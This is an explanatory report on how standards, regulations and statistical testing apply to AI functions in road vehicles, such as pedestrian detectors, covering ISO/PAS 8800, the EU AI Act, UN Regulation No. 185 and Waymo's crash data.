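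UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, focuses on vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case but lets developers choose their own methods. It lists many topics and common mistakes that the safety case must cover, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument is adequate. Developers must also define indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true once the vehicles are on the road.

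In an ASIL D review under ISO 26262, an assessor might ask whether the tests achieved modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Under UL 4600, an assessor might ask how the team knows that its detector recognises people in wheelchairs. The team could respond by presenting test results, using a different sensor or restricting where the vehicle drives.

UL 4600 grades its topics from mandatory to recommended, according to how free a developer is to leave them out. Unlike the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) in ISO 26262, these grades don't rise with the danger of a particular function. A developer can still use ASILs within a UL 4600 safety case, for example to decide how thoroughly to test the brake controller.

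### Do companies use ISO/PAS 8800?

The best evidence on how companies apply ISO/PAS 8800 is a master's thesis by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld at Chalmers University of Technology, written in partnership with IBM. They interviewed 12 practitioners and researchers. Some knew the document, but their organisations largely had no formal process for following it.

The interviews suggest several reasons. No law requires companies to follow ISO/PAS 8800, and it does not yet have the commercial standing of ISO 26262. Its requirements are also likely to change, so a company that follows them now may have to redo some of the work. One participant described the relationship between the standards and the industry as a "chicken and egg thing", in which the standards need experience from companies, but companies are waiting for the standards to mature.

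Another participant said that programmers often write a function before safety engineers analyse its hazards, so the team may learn only at the end which ASIL it should have worked to. The team may then need to add tests and documents and, if the function uses a neural network, also collect new images and retrain it.

The study had only 12 participants, two thirds of whom worked in Sweden, and it relies on what they reported about their work. But the researchers deliberately recruited many experts in vehicle safety, who are more likely than most engineers to know about a new safety specification. If formal use of it were common in their companies, some would probably have described it.

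Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mainly trials and advice. Skoglund and colleagues used the battery estimator to explore how an independent assessor could combine ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800, and Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm applied it to their hands-off driving example. The safety consultancy exida (2025) notes in slides on the specification that it can be unclear how to meet the data requirements. Volkswagen uses CARIAD's own method, so at least one large carmaker found it worthwhile to add something more specific.

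In a second round of interviews, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld asked six other practitioners whether AI tools could reduce the work of following ISO/PAS 8800. All six were open to this, particularly for handling data and collecting evidence from different places. They were least willing to let the tools derive safety requirements, and none accepted a process without human involvement. Their main reason was that a person or company has to be accountable if the car is unsafe.

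### A full standard in several parts

ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800, which it marked for revision on 10 February 2026. It first considered publishing the revision as another PAS in two parts, but abandoned that plan. The proposal for the second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, ended on 16 March, according to its ISO entry.

The replacement will be a full International Standard, ISO 8800. ISO registered the standard's first two parts as new projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will contain the definitions and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for every AI technology and use, and later parts could cover particular methods such as machine learning.

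So far, ISO has not announced that any part will grade methods by ASIL. If it ever publishes a table of machine-learning methods for each ASIL, those later parts would be a natural place for it, because a general part that has to cover every kind of AI can hardly specify how many weather conditions a camera network should be tested in at ASIL D.

ISO is also preparing a technical report with practical examples. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) gives 2 June 2026 as the project's start date. The examples could show companies what sufficient evidence looks like before the full standard is ready. They would help most with the missing step in the British example if they covered the same function at two ASILs and explained which numbers changed.

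## Does the law grade its demands by safety level?

The law mostly does not grade its demands by safety level. EU law and the United Nations vehicle regulations sort systems by what they do and who is driving, and systems of the same type face the same basic demands whatever their ASIL. A driverless shuttle needs a safety case whether it drives slowly around a hospital site or crosses a city. The law does not set ASILs, but the carmaker can use them inside that safety case.

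The titles of the UN regulations, as GlobalAutoRegs lists them, show how the sorting works:

| Type of system | UN Regulation |
|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking in cars and vans | No. 152 |
| Driver control assistance, roughly SAE Level 2 | No. 171 |
| Automated lane keeping | No. 157 |
| Automated driving systems | No. 185 |

The same pedestrian-detection network could fall under No. 152 in an ordinary car and under No. 185 in a driverless taxi. In the earlier ratings, removing the driver also raised the rating for a missed pedestrian from ASIL B to D. Sorting by type therefore roughly reflects controllability, one of the three ASIL ratings, but takes much less account of severity and exposure.

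The older regulations rely heavily on fixed tests. Under No. 157, for example, an automated lane-keeping system must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if the time to collision is more than

> v / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed. The first term is the shortest time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² would remove that difference before impact, and the second allows for a delay before the brakes act. At a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. The other car must also have been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds. The limit is the same whether a neural network or hand-written code detects the car.

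No. 157 brings in ISO 26262 indirectly. The regulation requires safety assessors to be competent in that standard, so they will probably expect to see ASILs in the manufacturer's documents.

### The AI Act's tiers

The EU AI Act has applied in stages since 2025. It has a grading of its own, which depends on what people use an AI system for:

| Tier | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | App for making fake intimate images of real people | Nobody may sell it or use it for this |
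| High-risk | AI safety component in a lift | Requirements on risk, data, documents and human oversight |
| Transparency | Chatbot | People must know they are dealing with an AI |
| Everything else | Spam filter | Very few duties |

For safety, the important category in the EU AI Act is "high-risk", and there are no levels above it. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs a third-party assessment under one of the laws in Annex I. Annex III lists other uses that the Act treats as high-risk wherever they occur.

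Annex I has two sections. The Act applies directly to high-risk AI in the products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and ships, and includes the two main EU laws on vehicle approval, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, according to the copy of the list published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy.

Article 2(2) exempts high-risk safety components in Section B products from almost the whole Act. The only parts that still apply are the classification rule, an article on testing in real conditions, and the final provisions, which amend the vehicle laws. The Act therefore does not directly require a carmaker to check the training data of its pedestrian detector.

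A car's voice assistant is not a safety component, so Article 2(2) of the EU AI Act does not exempt it. Its maker may have a direct duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, even though the maker of the neural network that controls the same car's brakes has almost no duties under the Act.

### Is driver assistance "high-risk"?

The AI Act classifies many driver assistance functions as high-risk, but that label suggests duties that carmakers do not have.

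*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, performance or non-safety aspects of user assistance does not qualify. The provider decides the intended purpose, but a component whose failure would endanger people or property qualifies even if the provider calls it a convenience.

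Applied to functions rated earlier, the definition gives roughly these results:

| Function | Level in the earlier examples | Safety component under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | D, because of unwanted braking | Yes, because its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Car adjusts its speed to traffic signs | C | Yes, because a failure could endanger people |
| Traffic sign display | No ASIL | Possibly, if the carmaker intends it to prevent speeding |

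The label under the Act doesn't depend on how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the situation arises or whether a driver could intervene. Functions at ASIL A and ASIL D get the same label, and a sign display with no ASIL might get it too.

The label does not apply yet either, because the July amendment postponed both the classification rule for AI in products and the main high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028.

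Systems that recognise emotions may be an exception, because the Act lists them in Annex III. Article 2(2) exempts vehicle AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), and doesn't mention Annex III. A carmaker whose system detects angry drivers could therefore face the Act's requirements directly from December 2027. The carmaker might argue that the system is also a safety component and so exempt, and the wording does not clearly settle this.

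### What vehicle law must take into account

The Act affects cars indirectly. Its Article 109, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, adds a paragraph to Regulation 2019/2144. Under that paragraph, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission writes detailed rules for automated vehicles that concern AI safety components. Article 107 adds a similar sentence to Regulation 2018/858.

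These are the requirements, with what each might mean for a pedestrian detector:

| Article | Subject | For a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Look for hazards throughout the detector's life and reduce them |
| 10 | Data | Use representative images, including children |
| 11 and 12 | Documents and logs | Describe the network and record events |
| 13 | Information for users | State its accuracy and limits |
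| 14 | Human oversight | Let a person monitor it and intervene |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each |

Article 10 would probably add the most, because existing vehicle rules already cover hazards, documentation, event recorders and cybersecurity. Its requirement for representative data would have caught the lack of children in SMIRK's training images. Article 14's requirement for human oversight is harder to transfer, because nobody in a driverless taxi can oversee a detector that has half a second to react. The Commission would have to adapt it, for example by applying it to remote staff who can stop the service.

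Copying the whole list into vehicle law would still not produce anything like ASILs. "Appropriate" leaves room for stricter accuracy where the danger is greater, but the Act gives no scale. Where the Act explicitly scales effort, it sometimes does so by something other than danger. Under the amended Article 17, for instance, quality management must be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation, although small companies must still reach the level of protection the Act requires.

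### Have any vehicle rules on AI followed?

So far, EU vehicle law has no rules that put these requirements into effect. The Commission amended its regulation on automated driving in March 2026, using the power that Article 109 concerns, but the amendment's recitals and articles do not mention AI. The Commission was not yet under the Article 109 duty, which has applied only since 27 July 2026. The March version is still the current one in the EU's legal database.

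The July amendment sets no deadline for cars. Its preamble states only that laws like those on vehicles will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". The amendment does set a deadline for machinery, which it moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must adopt AI requirements for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the Act's high-risk requirements and its rules on quality management and incident reporting.

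The amendment did add Article 60a, which allows EU countries to let companies test high-risk AI for Section B products in real conditions to see whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. A country that allows this must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the company must agree a test plan with the authorities. A carmaker could therefore check its detector on the road against requirements that do not yet bind it. If companies share the results, this could give the Commission useful evidence before it writes the vehicle rules.

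### EU rules for driverless vehicles

The main EU rules on driverless vehicles are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They cover vehicles that operate in a set area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves. Approval involves five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the manufacturer does | For a pedestrian detector in a shuttle |
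|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Runs a system for finding and controlling risks, which the authority audits | Decides who may release a retrained network |
| Documentation | Explains the design, its limits and its hazards | Explains what happens when the camera misses someone |
| Scenarios | Shows how the vehicle handles normal driving, emergencies and failures | Covers people who step out while the shuttle is turning |
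| Tests | Demonstrates performance on tracks and roads, and justifies any simulation | Drives at dummies in different positions |
| In-service reporting | Reports safety problems after approval | Reports a collision with a pedestrian |

None of these legal requirements depends on an ASIL. Manufacturers submit the same kinds of document for a slow shuttle as for a fast one, but the fast shuttle has to handle harder scenarios. In effect, the operational design domain helps determine how demanding the requirements are, as an ASIL does under ISO 26262.

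The regulation also gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an indicative acceptable rate for introducing these vehicles. Manufacturers may justify another measure. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles running 12 hours a day would drive about 6.6 million hours a year, so that rate would mean about two deaths every three years.

This figure covers the whole vehicle and every cause of death, so an engineer still has to work out the pedestrian detector's share. The French PRISSMA project also found that the regulation's performance requirements do not mention any AI component. They describe what the vehicle must do, so an authority can refuse approval because a shuttle hits a dummy, but it has no specific requirement to enforce for the network's training data or robustness.

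This approach has some merit. A rule about neural networks might be out of date in a few years, and failing to detect a pedestrian is equally dangerous whatever kind of software is responsible. But a vehicle can pass a limited set of tests with a network that would fail in other conditions, so the approach relies heavily on how well the authority scrutinizes the rest of the documents.

### What changed in March 2026

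Alongside the regulation, a small-series scheme lets manufacturers sell driverless vehicles but caps registrations at 1,500 of each type per year in the EU. The cap limits how many people a mistake can hurt, though it does not make any single vehicle safer.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares the way for lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It adds a separate annex of technical requirements and scenarios for parking at very low speed. The Commission started there because the technology is already available and new UN rules on steering and braking have removed a legal obstacle. Valet parking is also the use in which a crash is least likely to kill. This separate treatment is about as close as EU vehicle law comes to grading its demands by danger, and it is based on type of use.

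Two smaller changes matter for AI. The amended text defines a "tactical function" to include perceiving the vehicle's surroundings and planning its manoeuvres, without mentioning how a system does either. This covers the work the neural networks do. The manufacturer must also extend its safety management to suppliers through contracts or other arrangements, so a carmaker that buys its pedestrian-detection network can't simply rely on the supplier's assurance that the network is safe.

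### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different agreements. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China.

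Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 members, so 13 would have to object. Every member that took part in the June vote supported the regulation, so it will very probably enter into force at the end of January 2027.

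The draft global regulation's central requirement is that an automated driving system be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a safety case, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and must keep monitoring the vehicles after sale. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail limits, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

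The change from No. 157 is considerable for a pedestrian detector. A test with a formula gives a definite result but covers only the situations its writers anticipated, whereas a safety case can cover children, wheelchairs and fog but requires someone to judge whether its argument is good enough. Two authorities might disagree, and under the 1958 agreement an approval from the more lenient one is valid in the other's country.

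Manufacturers can also interpret the benchmark of a careful driver differently. Draft guidance describes it as a general, technology-neutral comparison and says each manufacturer should explain how it applies the benchmark. One company might compare its car with the average performance of alert drivers, and another with an expert's reactions in a simulator. The guidance is meant to make such choices more consistent, but the forum does not expect to adopt it until March 2027.

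British officials have pointed out a more basic problem. In a September 2026 paper, they found that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them, and that some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. Drafters can correct this, but until they do, a manufacturer may not know what evidence an authority will want.

### Watching for trouble after approval

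Monitoring matters more when the tests before approval are less definite. The European Commission has studied warning signs that could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, such as how closely a car follows the one ahead. Its researchers used an existing dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to check how well each sign distinguished crashes from normal driving.

Following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random crash and one random stretch of normal driving, following distance would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time. The result is promising, but the data came from human drivers. An automated car may keep a perfect distance from the car ahead and still fail to detect a pedestrian, so a regulator would need other indicators of perception errors. It could, for example, count how often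 the camera detects a person much later than the lidar does.

### AI in the UN negotiations

Regulation No. 185 was meant to be technology neutral, and the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir praising it for this. But some governments already think that driving systems based on machine learning need additional requirements.

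In October 2026, Japan raised the subject of end-to-end systems, where one model does all the driving. Its paper describes advantages, such as less dependence on detailed maps, but also Japan's concerns that nobody can see how the model decides, reliably repeat its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. These concerns matter for the safety case because a maker that can't find out why its shuttle hit someone also can't show that the next version is better. Japan proposes to list the problems first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

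The Netherlands made a different proposal the same month. It would require each company to have an AI management system that covers data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, and follows standards such as ISO 26262. Authorities would check the company, so they would not need AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update.

The Dutch proposal would be practical for companies that retrain often, but it requires a lot of trust, because retraining can invalidate earlier test results. A company could follow every procedure in its management system and still release a detector that is worse at night. A 2023 UN draft resolution on AI in vehicles was stricter. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it said that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. The Dutch proposal would be safer if it also required each new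 version to pass a fixed set of tests before release.

British officials are considering whether an authority could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as it already can with lights and tyres. A supplier could then have its system audited once and sell it to several carmakers. But the officials warn that the requirements may be hard to divide, that a supplier might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

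The group responsible for the next phase of the UN rules must deliver its proposals by January 2029. Its list of topics includes end-to-end AI but not a set of safety levels for AI.

### Driver assistance has separate rules

Most AI on the road today helps a human driver, so it falls outside the rules on automated driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It has sections on validating the system and monitoring it in use, so a carmaker's duties continue after approval even at Level 2. Carmakers apply for approval under this regulation whether the hazards of their lane-centring system reach ASIL B or ASIL D.

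### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a car type before sale. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and seek recalls afterwards, as it did with Autopilot. Many of the standards assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project that reviewed how 81 of the standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs.

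NHTSA has been considering a broader approach since at least 2020, when its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on how to define and assess the safety of automated driving. In January 2026, it also asked for comments on the global regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for bringing such a regulation into national law, in whole or in part, but may report that it cannot. The June vote therefore created no duty for American carmakers.

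For now, NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters that include safety management and safety cases. The comment period runs until at least July 2027. Federal law doesn't require an American carmaker to show anyone a safety case before putting a driverless car on sale, though the carmaker can choose to follow the guidance, use ASILs throughout and hire an outside assessor.

China is also outside the 1958 agreement. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's national regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions. The added detail could make approvals more predictable than a safety case alone would, but it could also encourage companies to tune their cars to the listed tests, as fixed tests tend to do.

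The United Kingdom belongs to the 1958 agreement, so it can use Regulation No. 185. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is nearly the same benchmark as the UN's, and it applies to the vehicle's driving as a whole. To meet it, a company whose pedestrian detector is rated ASIL D would still have to show how safely the car drives.

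## Can testing show that an AI function has earned its level?

Testing can show that an AI function fails rarely enough if the acceptable rate is fairly high, such as one failure in 1,000 hours. It can't directly show the rates that engineers associate with ASIL D, because no test fleet can drive enough hours. This limit matters because measured performance is the obvious substitute for the ISO 26262 methods that don't work on neural networks. Engineers can show lower failure rates by measuring the parts of a redundant system separately, but the result then depends on how often the parts fail together.

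### The rule of three

Suppose a function fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through n hours without failing is

> P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how high λ could still be. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a failure-free test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

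> e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. The last column of the table assumes 100 test cars that each drive eight hours a day.

| Rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 100 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour) | 300 million | 1,000 years |

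A single failure during the last test would raise the requirement to about 470 million hours.

The 10⁻⁸ in the last row is ISO 26262's target for random hardware failures at ASIL D. The standard sets no such target for software or AI, so applying this one to a neural network is only an analogy. The first two rates are more realistic goals for a test. Werling and colleagues suggest the first for a lane-keeping system with an attentive driver, and the earlier ISO 21448 example allowed ghost braking at the second. Both rates are acceptable only because other people prevent most of the crashes.

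The rule of three is also fairly cautious. Werling and colleagues use an average estimate instead of an upper bound, which gives about 1/n after n trials without a failure. They therefore need about two million encounters to support a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the rule of three requires six million. With the smaller test, however, the true probability still has a 37% chance of being higher than the estimate.

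### Errors come in runs

A network that examines ten images a second processes 36,000 in an hour. Counting images lets a tester collect evidence faster only if errors in successive images are independent, and they usually aren't.

Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 1% of images, and the car needs to detect a person in only one of ten images. The car fails once in 10²⁰ encounters if the misses are independent, but once in 100 if the network misses the same 1% of people every time, as the stop-sign detector might miss the same signs.

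Misses were far from independent in tests of SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake. Borg and colleagues report that its pedestrian network missed the person in 210 of about 152,000 images within 80 metres. Two or more misses occurred in 201 of the 152,395 sequences of five images, compared with about three expected if misses had been independent.

Correlated images also provide less evidence than their number suggests. SMIRK's final check used 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they came from 1,848 scenarios and only three human figures. A thousand more images of the same three figures would add very little evidence about how SMIRK performs on others.

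### SMIRK's thresholds and results

The SMIRK team did not derive its limits from an acceptable number of injuries. It took the 93% detection rate from an example in AMLAS, the safety-case method it was following, and checked that the figure worked for SMIRK. Earlier research inspired the limits on missed pedestrians and false detections. The team took the four-second threshold for time to collision from an existing design and checked it against braking distances. It required a processing rate of ten images a second because a faster rate would hardly shorten the stopping distance.

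These results are for images the developers had never used. The safety check is the second network, which rejects images unlike those in the training set.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
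| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the specification, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. In the last row, however, the complete system meets only the looser limit that the team used in the test and would fail the requirement as written.

Without the safety check, the pedestrian network made too many false detections. The developers had adjusted it to a false detection rate of 0.1% on the development data, but the rate doubled on the new figures and shapes. The safety check cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Nearly 90% of those misses involved one figure, a construction worker, probably because nobody in the training images dressed like that. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so a single error by the safety check becomes a run of errors.

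Results were better for children, even though the training images contained none. The complete system detected the child in 99.4% of images within 80 metres, but in only 76% beyond that distance, which is outside the range SMIRK has to cover.

A false detection does not always mean ghost braking, either. The team also counted a detection as false if the box fitted a real person badly. All 23 false detections that remained after the safety check were of this kind, and braking would have been correct if the person was on a collision course. Engineers therefore have to test the whole system to estimate how often a car will brake for nothing.

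The team tested SMIRK in the simulator on 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at almost full speed. SMIRK also braked when the team repeated the 25 scenarios with small random changes.

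Even if those 50 runs had been a random sample of real encounters, SMIRK could still miss up to 6% of pedestrians by the rule of three. The team picked the runs for variety, so they don't support even that bound. Tests like these are good for exposing gross errors, but they have far too few runs to establish a failure rate for any ASIL.

SMIRK is still a demonstrator for use in simulators. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a complete safety case for this kind of component but does not extend its tests. Hawkins' stop-sign example improves on SMIRK's thresholds in one respect, by deriving its own from an acceptable rate of missed signs.

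### Dividing up the risk

Werling and colleagues start even further back, with injuries. Their framework supported the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Their examples use simplified numbers.

Engineers first set a limit for the whole car. In one example, accident statistics show 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours of human driving, so the automated car must cause fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers then assign a share of this limit to each hazardous scenario. They can accept a scenario that uses very little of the limit, such as a tree falling between two cars. If staying within a scenario's share would require an unrealistically low failure rate, they can change the product, as in one example where the team drops automatic lane changes. Otherwise, they set a safety requirement and design the car to meet it.

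The main example is again the partly blocked lane, where a stopped vehicle juts into the car's path. Instead of testing this two million times, the team combines smaller sets of data:

- Cars already on the road record how often the scenario occurs and how fast they are travelling.
- On a test track, the team re-enacts the scenario 1,000 times and measures when the camera, lidar and radar each detect the obstacle.
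- Published accident data give the chance of injury at different collision speeds.

The car brakes when two of its three sensors signal it to. A simulation draws random combinations of the measured values, calculates whether the car stops in time, and estimates the injuries.

The first design failed. In 100,000 simulated encounters, the estimated chance of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. The scenario occurs 0.02 times an hour, which gives

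> 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.02 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour

This one scenario used over seven times the budget for the entire car. Most of the risk came from braking too late at higher speeds. Complete misses could explain at most a fifth of the injuries, because two sensors would both miss the obstacle about once in 90,000 encounters, based on the track results. The example's solution is to limit how much faster the car may go than traffic in neighbouring lanes.

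A pass rate for each sensor would not have revealed this. The approach also saves test time through careful choice of experiments. In an exercise with artificial data, 100 runs that changed one factor at a time missed the effect of the obstacle's angle, while 96 runs that covered all 16 combinations of four factors detected it.

### What the calculation assumes

Whether 1,000 encounters can replace two million depends on how often the sensors fail together, and 1,000 encounters are too few to measure that. Even if no two sensors miss the same obstacle in the track tests, the probability of a double miss could still be 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three, about 270 times the calculated value. Confidence in the lower figure therefore rests mostly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently.

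Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background, and that rain both shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances. They model such shared causes of failure explicitly where they can identify them, but acknowledge that the dependence between failures is hard to estimate when failures are rare. The simulation's margin of error, about 20% either way, covers only random sampling and not mistakes in the model.

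The framework keeps ISO 26262's method lists for ordinary software and relies on them to control bugs. It uses measurement for performance limitations, such as a late detection. In the example, developers treat the program that counts the sensors' votes as ASIL B software and test it with full line and branch coverage. They train the sensors' neural networks under ISO/PAS 8800 and then measure how well the networks perform. This division seems sensible because each kind of evidence covers something the other handles badly.

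According to Werling and colleagues, BMW's system is operating within expectations on the road. The lead author works for BMW, and three co-authors work for its partners or a university. The paper gives no failure counts, so outsiders can't compare the predictions with the results.

### Can prior confidence make up for missing miles?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot support very high confidence in any critical system, with or without AI. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Testers would therefore need a billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years, to have a 50% chance of a billion more. Even with 1,000 copies running non-stop, this would take over a century.

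How much this matters for cars depends on the safety target. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American road death rate at a little over ten per billion miles. At the average speed they use, 30 mph, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so ten million hours without a death would show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers. But they think the public may demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, compared with about 3,200 in ordinary traffic. Showing that a fleet was 100 times safer would take a billion hours without a death.

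Aircraft makers meet comparable targets without testing for that long, because they have other reasons to trust their systems. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference. With this method, if careful development makes engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults, n failure-free hours can support a prediction of another 10n failure-free hours.

Most of this benefit comes from the confidence the engineers already had. Someone who is 95% sure that a system has no faults is also at least 95% sure that no fault will ever make it fail. Nobody can reasonably start with that belief about a pedestrian-detection network, so the method that works for aircraft software doesn't work here.

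A company could also build up confidence in stages. It might release a small fleet that will drive 100,000 hours in its first year, and use each year's record to justify a larger fleet the next. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing could be enough for the first year. An AI component without that prior confidence would need much more testing before the first release. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this approach when it relies only on tests and experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users face a higher risk, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is acceptable from the start.

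Companies can also learn from failures. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. This long-run gain is a good reason to investigate every near miss, but it can't justify releasing a car whose initial risk is too high.

They prefer to put less trust in the AI and surround it with simpler systems that can catch its errors. Whatever checks a pedestrian detector also has to perceive the road, often with another network, so they recommend diverse checks in several layers. Werling and colleagues' three sensors are an example. The main remaining dispute is how much credit engineers should give such a design when they can't fully measure the failures its parts share.

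### Waymo's 271 million miles

The most evidence from the road comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which has analysed over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim of 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Together, the 82% and the 841 imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. That gap is too large to be explained by chance. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction is between about 79% and 85%, allowing for random variation in Waymo's own crashes.

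The benchmark is the weaker part. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, calls the results promising but advises caution about the method. Empty cars may distort the comparison because they have no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, whereas an ordinary car always has at least a driver. But empty seats can't explain why the gap between Waymo and the benchmark is larger for pedestrians and cyclists, as Loupia reports.

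An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies one city as an exception, so the average may not apply everywhere Waymo operates next.

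Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places they serve. The evidence on rarer events is weaker. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's figure for serious crashes, but deaths are rarer still. Even if a fleet drove 271 million miles without a death, by the rule of three its true death rate could still be as high as 11 per billion miles, about the American average.

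The rates associated with ASIL D would take longer to demonstrate. The 300 million hours of driving required is nine billion miles at 30 mph. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's fleet currently drives 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would take 45 years to cover the distance.

An AI function can also have a specific defect despite performing well on average. Carscoops reported two Waymo safety recalls in November 2026 (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Unlike a human driver's bad habit, a software defect can affect every car that runs the same version.

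### One component, one update

Crash statistics measure the whole car in the places where its operator chooses to run it. They don't show how often one network misses a pedestrian, because another sensor may have detected the person or the car may have been driving slowly. If a carmaker put the same network in a car with only a camera, those statistics would no longer apply.

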